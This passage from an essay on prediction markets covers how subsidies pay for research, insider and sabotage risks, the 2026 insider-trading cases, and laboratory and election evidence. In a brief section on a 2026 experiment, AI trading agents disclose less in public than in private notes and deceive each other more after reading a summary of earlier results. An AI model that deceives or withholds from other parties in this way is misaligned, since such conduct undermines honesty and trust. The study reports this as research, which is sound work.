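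Ben uses Ann's test without paying for it and gets most of the benefit. Suppose the sponsor uses a quadratic rule that charges each estimate $1 times the square of its error. Ann can expect to make 15 cents from the test, and Ben can expect to make 60 cents by trading after her. If the test costs 20 cents, Ann won't buy it, even though it would reveal 75 cents' worth of information.

But if the test is cheap enough for Ann to buy, Ben's free ride helps the sponsor, because it turns a vague hint into a certain answer. In the main version of the example, traders can buy any amount of information, and Galanis and Mikhalishchev set the cost of a signal at *c* times the entropy it removes. When *c* is above 4.5, nobody buys anything. Just below 4.5, Ben starts buying in states 1 and 4, where he is unsure between $0 and $3 and so has the most to gain.

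The 4.5 follows from the quadratic rule. A signal that moves Ben's probability from 50% by a small amount *d* changes his estimate by 3*d* dollars and earns him 9*d*². It removes about 2*d*² nats of uncertainty, so it costs 2*cd*². He makes a profit if *c* is less than 4.5.

Any purchase that moves Ben's estimate shows Ann which pair of states he is looking at, so she can work out the answer. Galanis and Mikhalishchev measure accuracy as 1 minus the average error in dollars. When *c* falls below 4.5, the market's accuracy jumps from 0.25 to 1.

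A poll, which averages estimates that all the traders give at the same time, is exactly as accurate as the market while *c* is above 4.5. As *c* falls below that, the poll improves only gradually, because Ann never sees Ben's estimate and so can't combine it with what she knows. The market's advantage over the poll is therefore greatest just below 4.5. Ben has bought almost no new evidence at that point, so almost all of the jump in the market's accuracy comes from pooling what he and Ann already knew.

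Galanis and Mikhalishchev sort contracts into three classes, using only what they pay in each state:

- Contracts that pay a different amount in every state, like the one in the example. Their prices reach the truth once information is cheap enough, whoever is trading.
- Contracts that pay the same amount in two states and more than that in two others, or less in two others. Their prices can get stuck however cheap information becomes, as long as it isn't free.
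- Contracts that pay one amount in a single state and another amount in all the rest, or that have one best state, one worst state and the same payment everywhere else. Their prices always reach the truth, even if there is no information for sale.

The usual yes/no contract in real forecasting markets is in the second class, because most events can happen in several ways and fail to happen in several others. It may still be separable, as the contract in the sales example is, but only because of what the traders happen to know. Galanis and Mikhalishchev describe the first class as covering almost all contracts. That is true mathematically, since payments chosen at random would hardly ever coincide, but it is misleading about real forecasting markets.

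The joint venture shows how a price in the second class gets stuck. Suppose everyone knows that the two companies usually coordinate, so there is a 98% chance that their choices match, and learning one company's choice doesn't help a trader tell whether this is one of the exceptions. With *b* at $5,190, knowing for certain whether the choices match would be worth only $509, so a trader would not pay $600 to find out. If finding out cost less, the price would still get stuck, but closer to 100%. A price stuck at 98% does limited harm, though, because the choices differ only one time in fifty.

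### How much the assumptions matter

The $1.50 deadlock requires exactly the right odds. If state 1 were slightly more likely, Ann's estimate would differ by a cent or two depending on which pair of states she was considering, and Ben could infer the answer from that. Ostrovsky notes that for nearly all odds, traders pool their information even when the contract isn't separable, at least if they don't randomise.

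This lets the market pool what traders already know, but it still doesn't pay them enough to do research. If each company in the joint venture has a 51% chance of choosing the older standard, Ann's fact moves the price by about one percentage point, which in principle is enough for Ben to infer it. But with *b* at $5,190, that movement earns her about $1, and the fact still costs $1,000.

To read a one-cent change correctly, traders must also start from the same odds and know what each of them might have seen. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) studied traders who can't put precise probabilities on events and so behave cautiously. Separable contracts no longer guarantee that such traders will pool their information, and the sponsor's opening price can affect the final price. An experiment confirmed both points. The paper proposes a narrower class of "strongly separable" contracts, which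 work even for these traders. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) argues that scientific questions are especially difficult in this respect, because experts rarely have a complete list of what their colleagues might know.

Even traders who have been told all of this may not manage the reasoning. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave groups of three AI agents private clues that together revealed the answer to a yes/no question, and had them trade a separable contract on it. In theory, every market should have reached the truth. The median market put almost 100% on the right answer in the two easier puzzles, 73% in a harder one, and 50% in the hardest, no better than a coin toss. More capable models released by April 2026 did better on all but the hardest puzzle. They failed that one about as often, but tended to stay near 50%, whereas the earlier models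 had been confidently wrong. Experiments on human reasoning find a similar limit, with most people managing no more than two steps of "she knows that he knows" reasoning.

Ostrovsky also gives his traders an unlimited number of turns before the market closes. When the number of rounds is finite and only one trader is informed, he shows that the price gets close to the truth as the number of rounds grows. With several informed traders, he needs an extra condition that rules out equilibria where a trader's activity keeps pushing the price away from the truth. The number of rounds may not be the main obstacle in practice, since the AI agents did no better with nine rounds than with three.

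Traders need to reason less if they can prove what they know. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) finds that when traders' information can be verified, the price can reach the truth for any contract, separable or not. In the joint venture, Ann could publish a document showing the first company's choice, so Ben wouldn't need to infer it from a price that hadn't moved. But publishing earns her nothing, so this helps only if she already has the document.

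The most important assumption for research is that the traders' combined knowledge already contains the answer. Ostrovsky makes this assumption, as do Galanis and Mikhalishchev. It fits a company whose managers each know part of the sales figures, but not Hanson's neutrino example, where a cheap hint would not have helped because the traders' combined knowledge did not contain the answer.

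## When a subsidy buys nothing new

In Hanson's neutrino example, the answer stays unknown until somebody pays for an experiment. On many other questions, somebody already knows the answer, or everyone will know it soon whatever the sponsor does. A market scoring rule pays the same for a forecast whether or not it required new research, so a sponsor can spend a whole subsidy without getting any.

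### Foreknowledge and discovery

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge means learning early what everyone will eventually see, such as next year's weather. Discovery means finding something that would stay hidden unless somebody looked for it, such as a physical law or the millionth digit of π.

Foreknowledge can make one person rich without benefiting anyone else. In a version of Hirshleifer's example, every farmer expects to harvest 200 bushels of corn next year if the weather is good and 80 if it is bad. Farmers can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim to one bushel if the weather is good costs 0.3 bushels today, and a claim to one bushel if it is bad costs 0.5. Each farmer can also plant one extra bushel now, choosing whether it adds 2.5 bushels to the harvest in good weather or in bad. At these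 prices they all plant for bad weather, because the extra corn is then worth 1.25 bushels today, compared with 0.75 if they plant for good weather.

Now suppose one farmer secretly learns that the weather will be good. His claims on 82.5 bad-weather bushels are worthless, but nobody else knows that, so he swaps them for 137.5 good-weather bushels. He ends up with 337.5 bushels instead of 200, and his neighbours have 137.5 fewer between them. He doesn't change what he plants, because bad-weather corn still sells for more, so the total harvest is the same as if he had learned nothing. If everyone had heard the forecast before planting, each farmer would have harvested 2.5 bushels more.

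Hirshleifer's farmer is too small to move prices, but a trader in a subsidised market moves a price that everyone can see. Hirshleifer also noted that a speculator gains by publicising the news after betting on it. So foreknowledge can be useful to the public, but only if people can still act on it. The $1,000 report may be worth almost nothing if it comes out the day before an official announcement, even if nobody would otherwise have commissioned it.

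The profit from speculating on a discovery can also be too small. Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying to enforce the patent, with little success. Hirshleifer points out that Whitney could have speculated instead, since he knew before anyone else that cotton land and shipping sites were about to change in value. But an inventor with little money can only place small bets, and the price of cotton depends on much besides the gin. By contrast, a minor change in locomotive design might reroute a railway and earn a fortune for whoever bought the right land. Hirshleifer concluded that an invention's worth has no necessary relation to what its inventor can make by speculating on it.

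People who disagree may even pay for research that isn't worth doing. In another of his examples, a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. An owner who is sure of winning expects to make $90 from betting, which isn't enough to pay for the race, but several such owners will share the cost.

### An insider takes the $3,600

In the market that the sponsor set up to fund the $1,000 report, *b* is $5,190 and the price starts at 50 cents. An employee of the organisation that will announce the answer might already know it is yes. The employee could then buy about 23,850 contracts for $20,300, which would take the price to 99 cents, and make about $3,550 when they pay out. Buying more could raise the profit to almost $3,600. The sponsor would have the answer, but nobody would have done any research, and nobody would start with the price at 99 cents.

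This may still be a fair deal for the sponsor. The logarithmic rule costs *b* per nat of information, whoever supplies it. The report provides 0.193 nats for $1,000 and the insider provides 0.693 nats for $3,600, which is the same rate. That price is reasonable if the sponsor needed the answer early and had no cheaper way to get it.

*When should prediction markets be subsidized*, a post on the Ethereum Research forum, argues that a subsidy achieves the most when some people know much more than others. An insider has no research costs to recover and needs compensation only for the risk of revealing what they know. One of the post's examples is a market that encourages someone to leak information about an organisation, which it says could help or harm society. Suppose a company is hiding that its product failed a safety test, and its engineers know. Outsiders might never find this out however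 much they spent. Paying the engineers to reveal it is aggregation, because they already knew, but the public still learns something it would otherwise have missed.

But an insider's trades can also stop others from doing research. Suppose the report takes a month to prepare, and there is an even chance that an insider will trade during that month. If that happens, the researcher has wasted $1,000. They may lose much more if they think the insider is uninformed. If the report's answer is a mistaken "no" and they push the price from 99 cents back down to 20, they lose $8,300.

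The sponsor can make up for this risk by raising the stakes. With an even chance of an insider, *b* has to double to $10,380, so that the report earns $2,000 whenever no insider turns up. But the insider's profit doubles too:

| Chance that an insider trades first | *b* needed to fund the report | Average payment to insiders | Sponsor's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5,190 | $0 | $1,000 |
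| 10% | $5,770 | $400 | $1,400 |
| 50% | $10,380 | $3,600 | $4,600 |
| 90% | $51,900 | $32,380 | $33,380 |

The researcher receives $1,000 on average in every row, just enough to pay for the report. These figures assume that an insider who doesn't trade first never trades, and that the market closes before the answer becomes public. An insider who trades after the researcher costs the sponsor more but doesn't change what the researcher's contracts pay.

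A subsidy can also delay information that would have come out for free. An employee who might have told a journalist on Monday has a reason to keep quiet until the market opens on Friday.

### The cases of 2026

Most known cases involve ordinary exchanges, where other traders, not a sponsor, lose the money. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, the soldier Gannon Ken Van Dyke helped plan the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. Prosecutors allege that he opened a Polymarket account on 26 December, placed about 13 bets on events such as Maduro's removal from power by the end of January, and made a profit of about $410,000 on a stake of about $33,000. He has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began on 7 December 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of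 winning $400,000* (2026).

If the allegations are true, this was pure foreknowledge. The army already had the information, and the president announced the raid within hours. A few days' warning would have been of little use to the public but very useful to Maduro, so a more accurate price may well have had negative social value. The bets could also have cost genuine researchers money. An analyst who had paid for a careful study of Venezuelan politics, and concluded that Maduro would probably survive January, might have sold contracts to the soldier.

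In a pettier case, Kalshi announced in February 2026 that it had suspended a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast, who had traded about $4,000 on markets about his employer's videos. Kalshi's software had flagged the editor's near-perfect record on long shots, and other users had noticed it in the public trading data. His penalty came to $20,398, according to Axios' *Kalshi suspends users for violating its prohibition on trading of non-public information* (2026). Such a market seems unlikely to have paid for any research, and it is unclear who would have needed it.

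Kalshi said it had opened 200 investigations in a year. Polymarket has sent the names of dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). In September, an employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faced charges over bets on the firm's audit clients (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*).

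American law allows some trading on private information. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains the main anti-fraud rule of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates these exchanges. A trader generally breaks that rule only by deceptively obtaining or using confidential information, in breach of a duty to its source. Exchanges may set stricter rules. The CFTC rule suits a sponsor of research quite well, because a trader who commissions a survey and keeps the result secret would normally owe nobody such a duty. A ban on trading on any non-public information would exclude that trader as well as the soldier.

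### Paying for speed, or for the same study twice

A market that stays open when the news breaks also pays whoever reads the news fastest. Traders competing for this money will spend some of it on getting faster, which is as useless to everyone else as a courtsider's few seconds' lead. Schoenebeck and colleagues cite a $300 million fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago that cut a message's round trip from 14.5 milliseconds to 13.1.

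Research can turn into the same kind of race. Suppose the sponsor doubles *b* to $10,380 in the hope of getting more evidence. If only one trader can buy the $1,000 report, that trader keeps the extra money. If two can buy it, each has an even chance of being first to trade on its $2,000 worth of information, so each can expect to make $1,000, just enough to pay for a copy. At four times the original subsidy, traders may buy four copies, but the sponsor learns no more than one copy would provide. The market would gain new evidence only if a laboratory collected fresh data.

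Schoenebeck and colleagues' market with a deadline, which they call the Fair Prediction Market, also discourages copying. It pays each person for how much their report improves a forecast that already includes everyone else's. If three laboratories have all run the same conclusive experiment, none earns anything, because the other two laboratories' reports already settle the question. A laboratory that expects rivals to do the experiment therefore has good reason to spend less on it. The sponsor also gets no running forecast before the deadline.

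### Traders who can change the answer

Suppose a market on whether a company will launch a product on time stands at 80%, with *b* at $5,190. An engineer who can delay the launch without getting caught can buy "no" contracts from 20 cents upwards, then cause the delay so that they pay out, for a profit of $8,350. If the market stood at 95%, the profit would be $15,550. The profit from sabotage grows as the forecast gets closer to certainty, so good research can make sabotage more tempting. The price would also look accurate afterwards, because it would have fallen just before the delay.

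In *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) study this problem with two employees who bet on their own project while deciding each week how hard to work. If hard work has no cost or reward outside the market, they may slack off and misreport their beliefs. If it has a cost or reward within a suitable range, they report honestly and work exactly as they would have without the market, so employees who find the work costly still slack off.

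The result suggests that a company should keep the market's stakes small compared with what employees gain or lose through their work. But small stakes won't pay for expensive research. Di and colleagues also review a proposal to limit the size of trades, which would reduce manipulation but might stop honest traders from revealing everything they know. Another proposal uses payment rules that never reward harmful actions, but this means overpaying.

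A sponsor can avoid much of the problem by choosing questions that no small group controls. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* describes contracts on events that one or several people control as particularly open to manipulation. An election contract on a single candidate may fail this test, because the candidate can settle some such contracts by withdrawing. The other case that Kalshi announced in February concerned a candidate for governor of California who bet about $200 on his own candidacy. Kalshi banned him for five years. He has since left that race to run for Congress, though nothing suggests that the bet had anything to do with his decision. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, describes three later Kalshi cases against candidates who bet on their own campaigns.

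### What the remedies cost

The cheapest remedy is to keep the market closed while free or cheap information is spreading, as the Ethereum Research post recommends. A market on a policy's effects might open well after people have had time to discuss the policy, and close well before any data come out. In the example of the $1,000 report, closing the day before the announcement would save the sponsor about $2,600 on average. But the sponsor has to know when the news will arrive, and gets no updates while the market is closed. Delaying the opening also doesn't solve the problem of insiders, because they can wait for the market to open.

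The post also suggests slowly increasing the number of contracts on offer until somebody trades, stopping if the information would cost more than it is worth to society. This has the same advantage as a gradually rising subsidy. According to the post, the sponsor would still overpay if the cost of the information fell suddenly, as when a press release makes it free.

Insiders are hard to exclude. In June 2026, Kalshi began requiring traders in sensitive markets to verify where they work, according to The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that a new CFTC rule will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027. These measures should catch careless employees, but probably not relatives who trade on an employee's information. Small bets are especially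 hard to police because a few lucky guesses can look the same as trades based on a leak. Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026) describes an investigation into a handful of such bets. A market that excludes insiders also gives up their answer, which may be the only one available.

Schoenebeck and colleagues propose another market that pays traders according to how early their information arrives. At every moment, the sponsor's software compares the forecast with what it would have been without a given trader's report. The sponsor pays the trader for the improvement for as long as it lasts, and pays more at times when it values a good forecast more.

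Suppose the forecast is equally useful on each of the 30 days before an official announcement, and the stakes are the same as before. Someone who reports the answer on the first day earns $3,600. Someone who reports it one day before the announcement earns $120, and a program that reports it one second before earns about a seventh of a cent. In Schoenebeck and colleagues' simulations, traders in an ordinary market spent just as much on information that would arrive too late to be useful, while traders in the new market spent nothing on it.

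This removes the profit from speed races, but it makes slow research more expensive. If the $1,000 report takes ten days to prepare, it improves the forecast for only two-thirds of the period, so *b* has to rise by half, to about $7,780. Insiders can report on the first day and collect $5,400. The sponsor also has to decide in advance how quickly the forecast loses its value.

The design also assumes that each trader reports only once and that the errors in their signals are independent. If two traders have read the same report, which supports a forecast of 80%, the software counts it twice and raises the forecast to 94%. In an ordinary market, the second reader would see that the price was already 80 cents and not trade.

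The remaining option is to subsidise only questions to which nobody yet knows the answer. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed a related approach for exchanges as a whole, which would weigh a contract's useful information against the risks of manipulation, leaks and insider misuse, according to Akin's *CFTC Proposes New Framework for Regulating Prediction Markets*. A sponsor can be much stricter and ask who could know the answer today, when it will come out anyway, and what anyone would do differently if they had it sooner.

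A strict sponsor will end up with questions like the mass of the neutrino, which are the hardest to settle. A bet on next year's weather settles without any help, but a bet on a hidden fact about nature can't settle until somebody measures that fact, which may never happen. As Hirshleifer put it, in discovery "no news is bad news". The sponsor may therefore have to promise to pay for a decisive measurement before anyone will trade. Hanson's laboratory gets its money sooner by selling its contracts once other physicists accept its result, but the buyers still need to believe that somebody will eventually settle the question.

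## What experiments and real markets show

Traders in laboratory markets often buy too much research, although theory predicts that they will buy too little because anyone who can read the price shares the benefit without paying. Page and Siemroth (2017), in *An experimental analysis of information acquisition in prediction markets*, ran asset markets in which traders could buy information about what the asset was worth. On average, the traders who bought information lost money after accounting for its cost. Neither the buying nor the losses declined as the experiment went on.

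This doesn't fit Grossman and Stiglitz's model, in which people stop paying for information once it no longer leaves them better off than everyone else. Page and Siemroth compare it to experiments on contests, where several people spend money to win a single prize and often spend more in total than it is worth. If traders behave this way, a sponsor gets research for less than it cost to produce. Suppose a subsidy pays out $1,000 in total, and three traders each spend $500 on a separate survey in the hope of winning most of it. The sponsor then gets $1,500 worth of research for $1,000, and the traders cover the other $500.

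Page and Siemroth think overbuying of information helps explain why prediction markets forecast so well. In their experiment, prices were closer to the asset's true value when traders had acquired more information. Traders bought more if they had more money to trade, were less averse to risk, had less experience of financial markets, or already held some inconclusive information. The clues on sale may have been more useful to this last group because they could combine them with what they already knew.

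It is harder to say how much of this applies to real exchanges. People in laboratory experiments usually play for small sums over a few hours, and a professional who lost money on every survey would eventually give up or go broke. The finding about experience also suggests that professionals would overbuy less. In addition, the information in such an experiment already exists and the buyer gets it at once, whereas the laboratory in Hanson's neutrino example would have to work for three years without knowing what it would find. The experiment therefore tests whether people will pay for information, which is only part of what a sponsor of research needs to know.

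### Why bigger stakes lead to more research

The finding that richer traders buy more information matches a theory that one of the experimenters had already published. In a 2003 tournament, almost 2,000 people forecast football games, and two mock entrants that copied prediction market prices came sixth and eighth. Siemroth (2014), in *Why prediction markets work*, set out to explain such results. In the model, traders start with different opinions, don't mind risk, and take the price as given. They can put effort into research, such as searching the internet or talking to experts, before they bet. Each then puts all their money on whichever side looks underpriced to them.

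Research is worth something to these traders only if it might make them switch sides, as under the kinked scoring rule. The table applies this to the $1,000 report that is right 80% of the time, in a market where contracts cost 50 cents.

| Trader's own probability of "yes" | Value of the report per dollar staked | Stake needed to cover $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.60 | $1,667 |
| 60% | $0.40 | $2,500 |
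| 70% | $0.20 | $5,000 |
| 80% or more | $0 | No stake is enough |

The best customers for research are people with a lot of money and an opinion close to the market's.

How the money is divided therefore matters. A trader at 50% with $10,000 to bet expects to gain $6,000 from the report and buys it. If the same $10,000 is split equally among a hundred such traders, the report is worth only $60 to each, so none of them buys it and they all bet on their existing opinions. Richer traders also move the price more, because they buy more contracts. In one of Siemroth's numerical examples, allowing traders to do research brought the price about 10 percentage points closer to the outcome on average.

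Siemroth's theory has a large gap because its traders never try to learn from the price. Siemroth defends this assumption as realistic, since people on an exchange don't know each other's beliefs or budgets. But it also rules out the free-riding that causes the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox, so the model explains who has the strongest motive to investigate but not whether that motive survives when others can copy the result. Giving more weight to rich traders could also make the forecast worse if their opinions were less accurate to begin with.

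### How much of the information reaches the price

Corgnet and colleagues got less encouraging results from an experiment with 240 people and six treatments, which varied the cost of signals and how many each trader could acquire. Macrosynergy's *Information inefficiency in market experiments* reproduces long extracts from their results. Traders bought more signals when they were cheaper or more precise, and prices had smaller errors when traders had bought more, but the errors remained large. Average prices were fairly flat. When the asset's true value was the highest or lowest possible, prices didn't come close to it, even in the sessions with the most information.

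Traders who bought more signals made more from trading but less overall, because the signals cost more than they brought in. The exceptions were traders who bought when others didn't, and profit rose with a trader's share of all the signals bought in a period. This is roughly what Grossman and Stiglitz's model implies, since information is worth most when nobody else has it. Traders who scored well on tests of understanding others' intentions also earned more.

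In both experiments, people who bought information lost money after costs but kept buying, and more information meant smaller errors. The two papers differ on what counts as success. Page and Siemroth base their claim about accuracy on comparing markets that had more information with markets that had less, while Corgnet and colleagues stress how far prices remained from the truth. Prices can improve with every signal and still end up far from the right answer. In *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020) later listed both experiments among those that found substantial mispricing.

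That later paper also raises a doubt about what caused the mispricing. It reports an attempt to repeat a famous 1988 experiment in which Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder found that markets could pool free information. In one version, a certificate was worth 50, 240 or 490 units of play money, with equal probability. When it was worth 50, the experimenters told half the traders that it wasn't worth 240 and the other half that it wasn't worth 490. The first group would expect it to be worth 270 on average, and the second 145. A trader told "not 50" would have expected 365, so if nobody is willing to pay more than 270, traders can infer that nobody got that clue and the certificate must be worth 50. Traders who don't reason this way will push the price towards 270.

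Corgnet and colleagues repeated the experiment with 144 people and collected four times as much data as the original, but couldn't reproduce its successful pooling. They then let traders buy a separate contract on each outcome, and each contract paid the same amount no matter who held it. Prices in these markets fitted the theory of full pooling very well. Most real forecasting markets also have a separate contract for each outcome and the same payout per contract for every trader.

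The experiments with costly signals used a single asset, a format that failed even when the information was free, so their poor prices may have had little to do with the cost of information. An experiment that charged for signals in a market with separate contracts, the better format, could show whether the cost or the format was responsible. Separate contracts may not be enough either. According to the 2020 paper, Page and Siemroth found that they also failed to pool private information when all the signals together didn't settle the answer. This is usually the case in forecasting, because even the best research leaves some doubt.

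*How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?* (Page and Siemroth, 2021) gives a broader estimate, based on a large number of experiments in which the researchers knew exactly what information each trader held. Galanis gives the total as 664 markets from five studies. Prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information. If traders' private information together justified a rise from 50 cents to 80, a price that reflected half of that information would rise only to the mid-60s. The private share is close to the half that an insider reveals in Kyle's single-round model, but the experimental traders may simply have been poor at reading one another's orders.

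A sponsor therefore pays for a whole report, but the price reflects less than half of the information in it. This is also a reason to want traders to publish their findings after betting on them, as Hanson's laboratory planned to do, because the price should reflect nearly all of a finding once everyone can see it.

### What traders do when they can see each other's information

Publishing information has a drawback, though, because people who expect to get it free are less willing to buy it. In *Overweighting of public information in financial markets*, Ruiz-Buforn, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2020) released a public signal in a laboratory market and found that traders then demanded less information of their own. The price also became less informative, mainly because traders gave the public signal too much weight. A sponsor who opens a market by announcing the best available forecast might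 therefore discourage some of the research the market was meant to fund.

Seeing other traders' information can also discourage people from buying their own. In *Costly Information Acquisition, Social Networks, and Asset Prices*, Halim, Riyanto and Roy linked traders in networks so that they could see signals their neighbours had bought. Traders were tempted to free-ride on these signals, and the group acquired less information. Prices reflected the available information better, but they didn't become more informative overall because there was less information to reflect.

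In Corgnet and colleagues' experiment, telling people that others were buying information led them to buy less, even without seeing the signals those others had bought. This helps to explain why overbuying and free-riding can both occur in the same experiment. People may spend too much when they can't see how many rivals are buying information, and cut back when they can.

One way to protect the buyer's advantage is to hide the price. Asparouhova, Bossaerts and Yang (2017), in *Costly Information Acquisition in Decentralized Markets*, had people trade in private pairs instead of on an open exchange. Each of their five sessions had between 14 and 18 participants and most ran ten rounds, which went as follows:

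1. A hidden coin toss decided whether the urn held mostly orange or mostly blue balls, in a ratio of two to one.
2. Some traders received a free sample of nine balls. The others bid for a few more samples, not yet knowing whether they would be buyers or sellers.
3. Each buyer met a random seller. If the buyer's bid was above the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint and each saw the other's sample.
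4. The traders met new partners and did this once more. Then the experimenters revealed the coin toss and paid everyone.

A sample of nine balls is decent evidence, since most of them match the urn's main colour about 86% of the time. Buyers also valued the asset more than sellers did, whatever the colour, so both sides had a reason to trade besides their information. This difference in value, which the experimenters paid for, gets around the no-trade theorem.

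Traders bid $1.24 on average for a sample. Those with information, whether free or bought, earned about $1.65 more per round from trading than those without it. After subtracting what the winners paid, Asparouhova and colleagues found no difference in earnings. The buyers therefore roughly broke even, as they should under the theory, perhaps because an auction lets the price of information settle at its value. In an older experiment, Sunder auctioned information to traders on an open exchange, and the bids soon fell to zero.

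The contrast suggests that hiding prices keeps research profitable, but it might come from other differences between the two experiments. Asparouhova and colleagues didn't run an open exchange alongside their private one. They also gave traders only two chances to trade, so information had little time to spread.

Another of their results goes against the theory they were testing, under which information should be worth more when many others are informed, because a trader will meet better-informed partners. People bid an average of $1.32 for information when few of the others were informed and $1.08 when most were. Asparouhova, Bossaerts and Yang (2024), in the published version of the study, suggest that limits on people's reasoning could explain this. The result matches what Corgnet and colleagues found on an open market.

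Private trading protects the researcher by hiding the price from the public, but a sponsor who wants a forecast is usually paying for a price that the public can see.

### AI traders and free clues

In the 2026 experiment by Galanis, each AI agent received its clues for free before trading began, so the experiment tested only how markets combine information that traders already have. Its scale would be hard to match with people.

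Galanis formed twelve teams of three traders from eight language models. Eight teams used a single model each, and four used a mixture. The teams traded under Hanson's type of market scoring rule. Galanis varied the difficulty of the puzzle, the opening price, the number of rounds, whether agents could post public comments, and whether they were instructed to plan ahead. That made 144 combinations and 1,772 markets.

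Letting agents post comments made no significant difference to the price, though they might have solved the harder puzzles by sharing their clues. In 99% of markets, the agents wrote less in public, on average, than in their private notes to themselves. They also tended to reveal more in rounds three, six and nine, even in nine-round games, as though they had mistaken rounds three and six for the end. Galanis then ran another 1,728 markets in which the agents first read a summary of what had worked before, but prices did not improve and the agents deceived each other more.

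More capable agents made more money, but any given agent made less when the others in its market were more capable. If the clues had cost money, an agent facing more capable rivals would have had less reason to buy one, because its rivals would take more of the profit. Because the clues were free, the experiment can't show how strong this effect would be, or whether agents would buy too many clues, as people do. Developers have released more capable models since the last round of markets in April, so the failures on the hardest puzzle may be out of date.

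### Research and betting on the 2024 US election

Researchers cannot look up what a trader on a real exchange knew or what it cost them to learn it, but they can intervene in the market. Galanis describes a field experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), who pushed prices at random in 817 prediction markets and found that the effect was still present 60 days later. Because the pushes were random, we can be confident that they caused the difference. Any trader who spotted one could have profited from reversing it without learning anything new about the question. If traders left even that opportunity partly unused, it seems unlikely that many people were commissioning surveys to trade on those markets.

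The 2024 presidential election attracted far more money. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) compared several markets with the leading poll-based forecasts. They used the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, averaged over the days of the campaign's last month. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

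| Forecaster | Score for the national race | Steady forecast for Trump that would give the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Four markets without a tight cap on bets | 0.166 to 0.185 | 57% to 59% |
| PredictIt, which caps each trader at $850 per contract | 0.219 | 53% |
| Three models based on polls | 0.241 to 0.252 | 50% to 51% |

Trump's victory is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is only one event. Anybody who leaned towards Trump, for good reasons or bad, would have beaten the polls. The seven battleground states don't add much, since Trump won all of them and the polls tended to miss in the same direction. Kalshi also did better than two of the poll-based models in nineteen Senate races, which is somewhat stronger evidence. But even a long record of accuracy wouldn't show whether traders had found anything new. They might have read the public polls more sensibly, as Kalshi's weather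 traders seem to have done with public forecasts.

The differences between markets are more useful because they let us check Siemroth's theory. At a price of 50 cents, a trader limited by PredictIt's $850 cap expects to gain at most $510 from the $1,000 report, and so has no reason to buy it. Crane and Strumpf also think the cap hurt PredictIt's forecasts, but they attribute this to the cap stopping profit-seeking traders from setting the price. PredictIt's users also differed from those of other exchanges in ways that could have affected the result.

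Kalshi's markets on individual House districts are further evidence of this. The exchange opened 24 of them six days before the election, and they drew less than $250,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. These were the only set of contests where a poll-based model, FiveThirtyEight's, clearly beat Kalshi, scoring 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241 (lower is better). Few people would commission a poll of a district to win a share of $10,000. But the forecasts could also have been poor because the markets opened so late and had so few traders, whether or not larger stakes would have led anyone to do research.

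Crane and Strumpf's trading data also give some idea of whose losses pay for informed trading. People who had made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of the places they lived. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Harris and had the worst returns of any group. These one-time bettors look like the willing losers that informed traders need in order to profit. Heavy traders may have profited from research, skill with public data, or just being on the right side of one election.

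Théo, a French trader, commissioned a YouGov poll that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote. This is the best-documented case of a trader paying for new evidence. Unlike the election prices, the poll leaves little doubt that betting led someone to do research.

The poll's effect is less clear. Suppose Théo paid 60 cents per contract for the $50 million he added after seeing the results, and the poll raised his estimate of Trump's chances to 70%. He would have expected a profit of about $8.3 million on those contracts. The poll accounts for all of that expected profit if he would otherwise have stopped at his original $30 million, and for none of it if he would have added the $50 million anyway.

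The effect on the public forecast is even harder to establish. According to Crane and Strumpf, markets put Trump's chances five to ten percentage points above the poll-based models throughout the autumn. Théo approached YouGov only three weeks before the vote, so his poll can't explain all of that gap. Other people also couldn't tell why the bets were being made. The economist Rajiv Sethi told *The Wall Street Journal* that the high price for Trump on Polymarket probably came from manipulation, then withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after the trader's identity and motive became public. The price showed readers only a few extra percentage points, without the sample, question and numbers that a public poll would have given them.

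A trader who commissioned a poll, bet $80 million on it and lost would have little reason to talk to a reporter, so we may hear mostly about the successes. One success shows that trading profits can pay for a survey, but without knowing about the failures, we can't say how often they do or whether such surveys are worth the money on average.

### Cheaper data and share prices

The stock market has a much longer history and many more researchers than any forecasting exchange, but findings conflict on whether making information easier to get improves prices. Galanis cites Dugast and Foucault (2025), whose theoretical model implies that abundant data makes share prices more informative. Galanis also cites Weller (2018), who found that algorithmic trading can reduce how much research traders do, so that prices reflect less about how companies are doing. A likely reason is that fast programs can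 detect an informed trader's orders and move the price before the trader finishes buying.

Corgnet and colleagues suggest that new technology has opposing effects on how much information people buy. Competition between data providers makes information cheaper, which encourages buying. But online networks also make it easier to see what others are investigating, which discouraged buying in their experiment. Whether market prices improve depends on which effect is larger, and a laboratory experiment can't determine that for the stock market.

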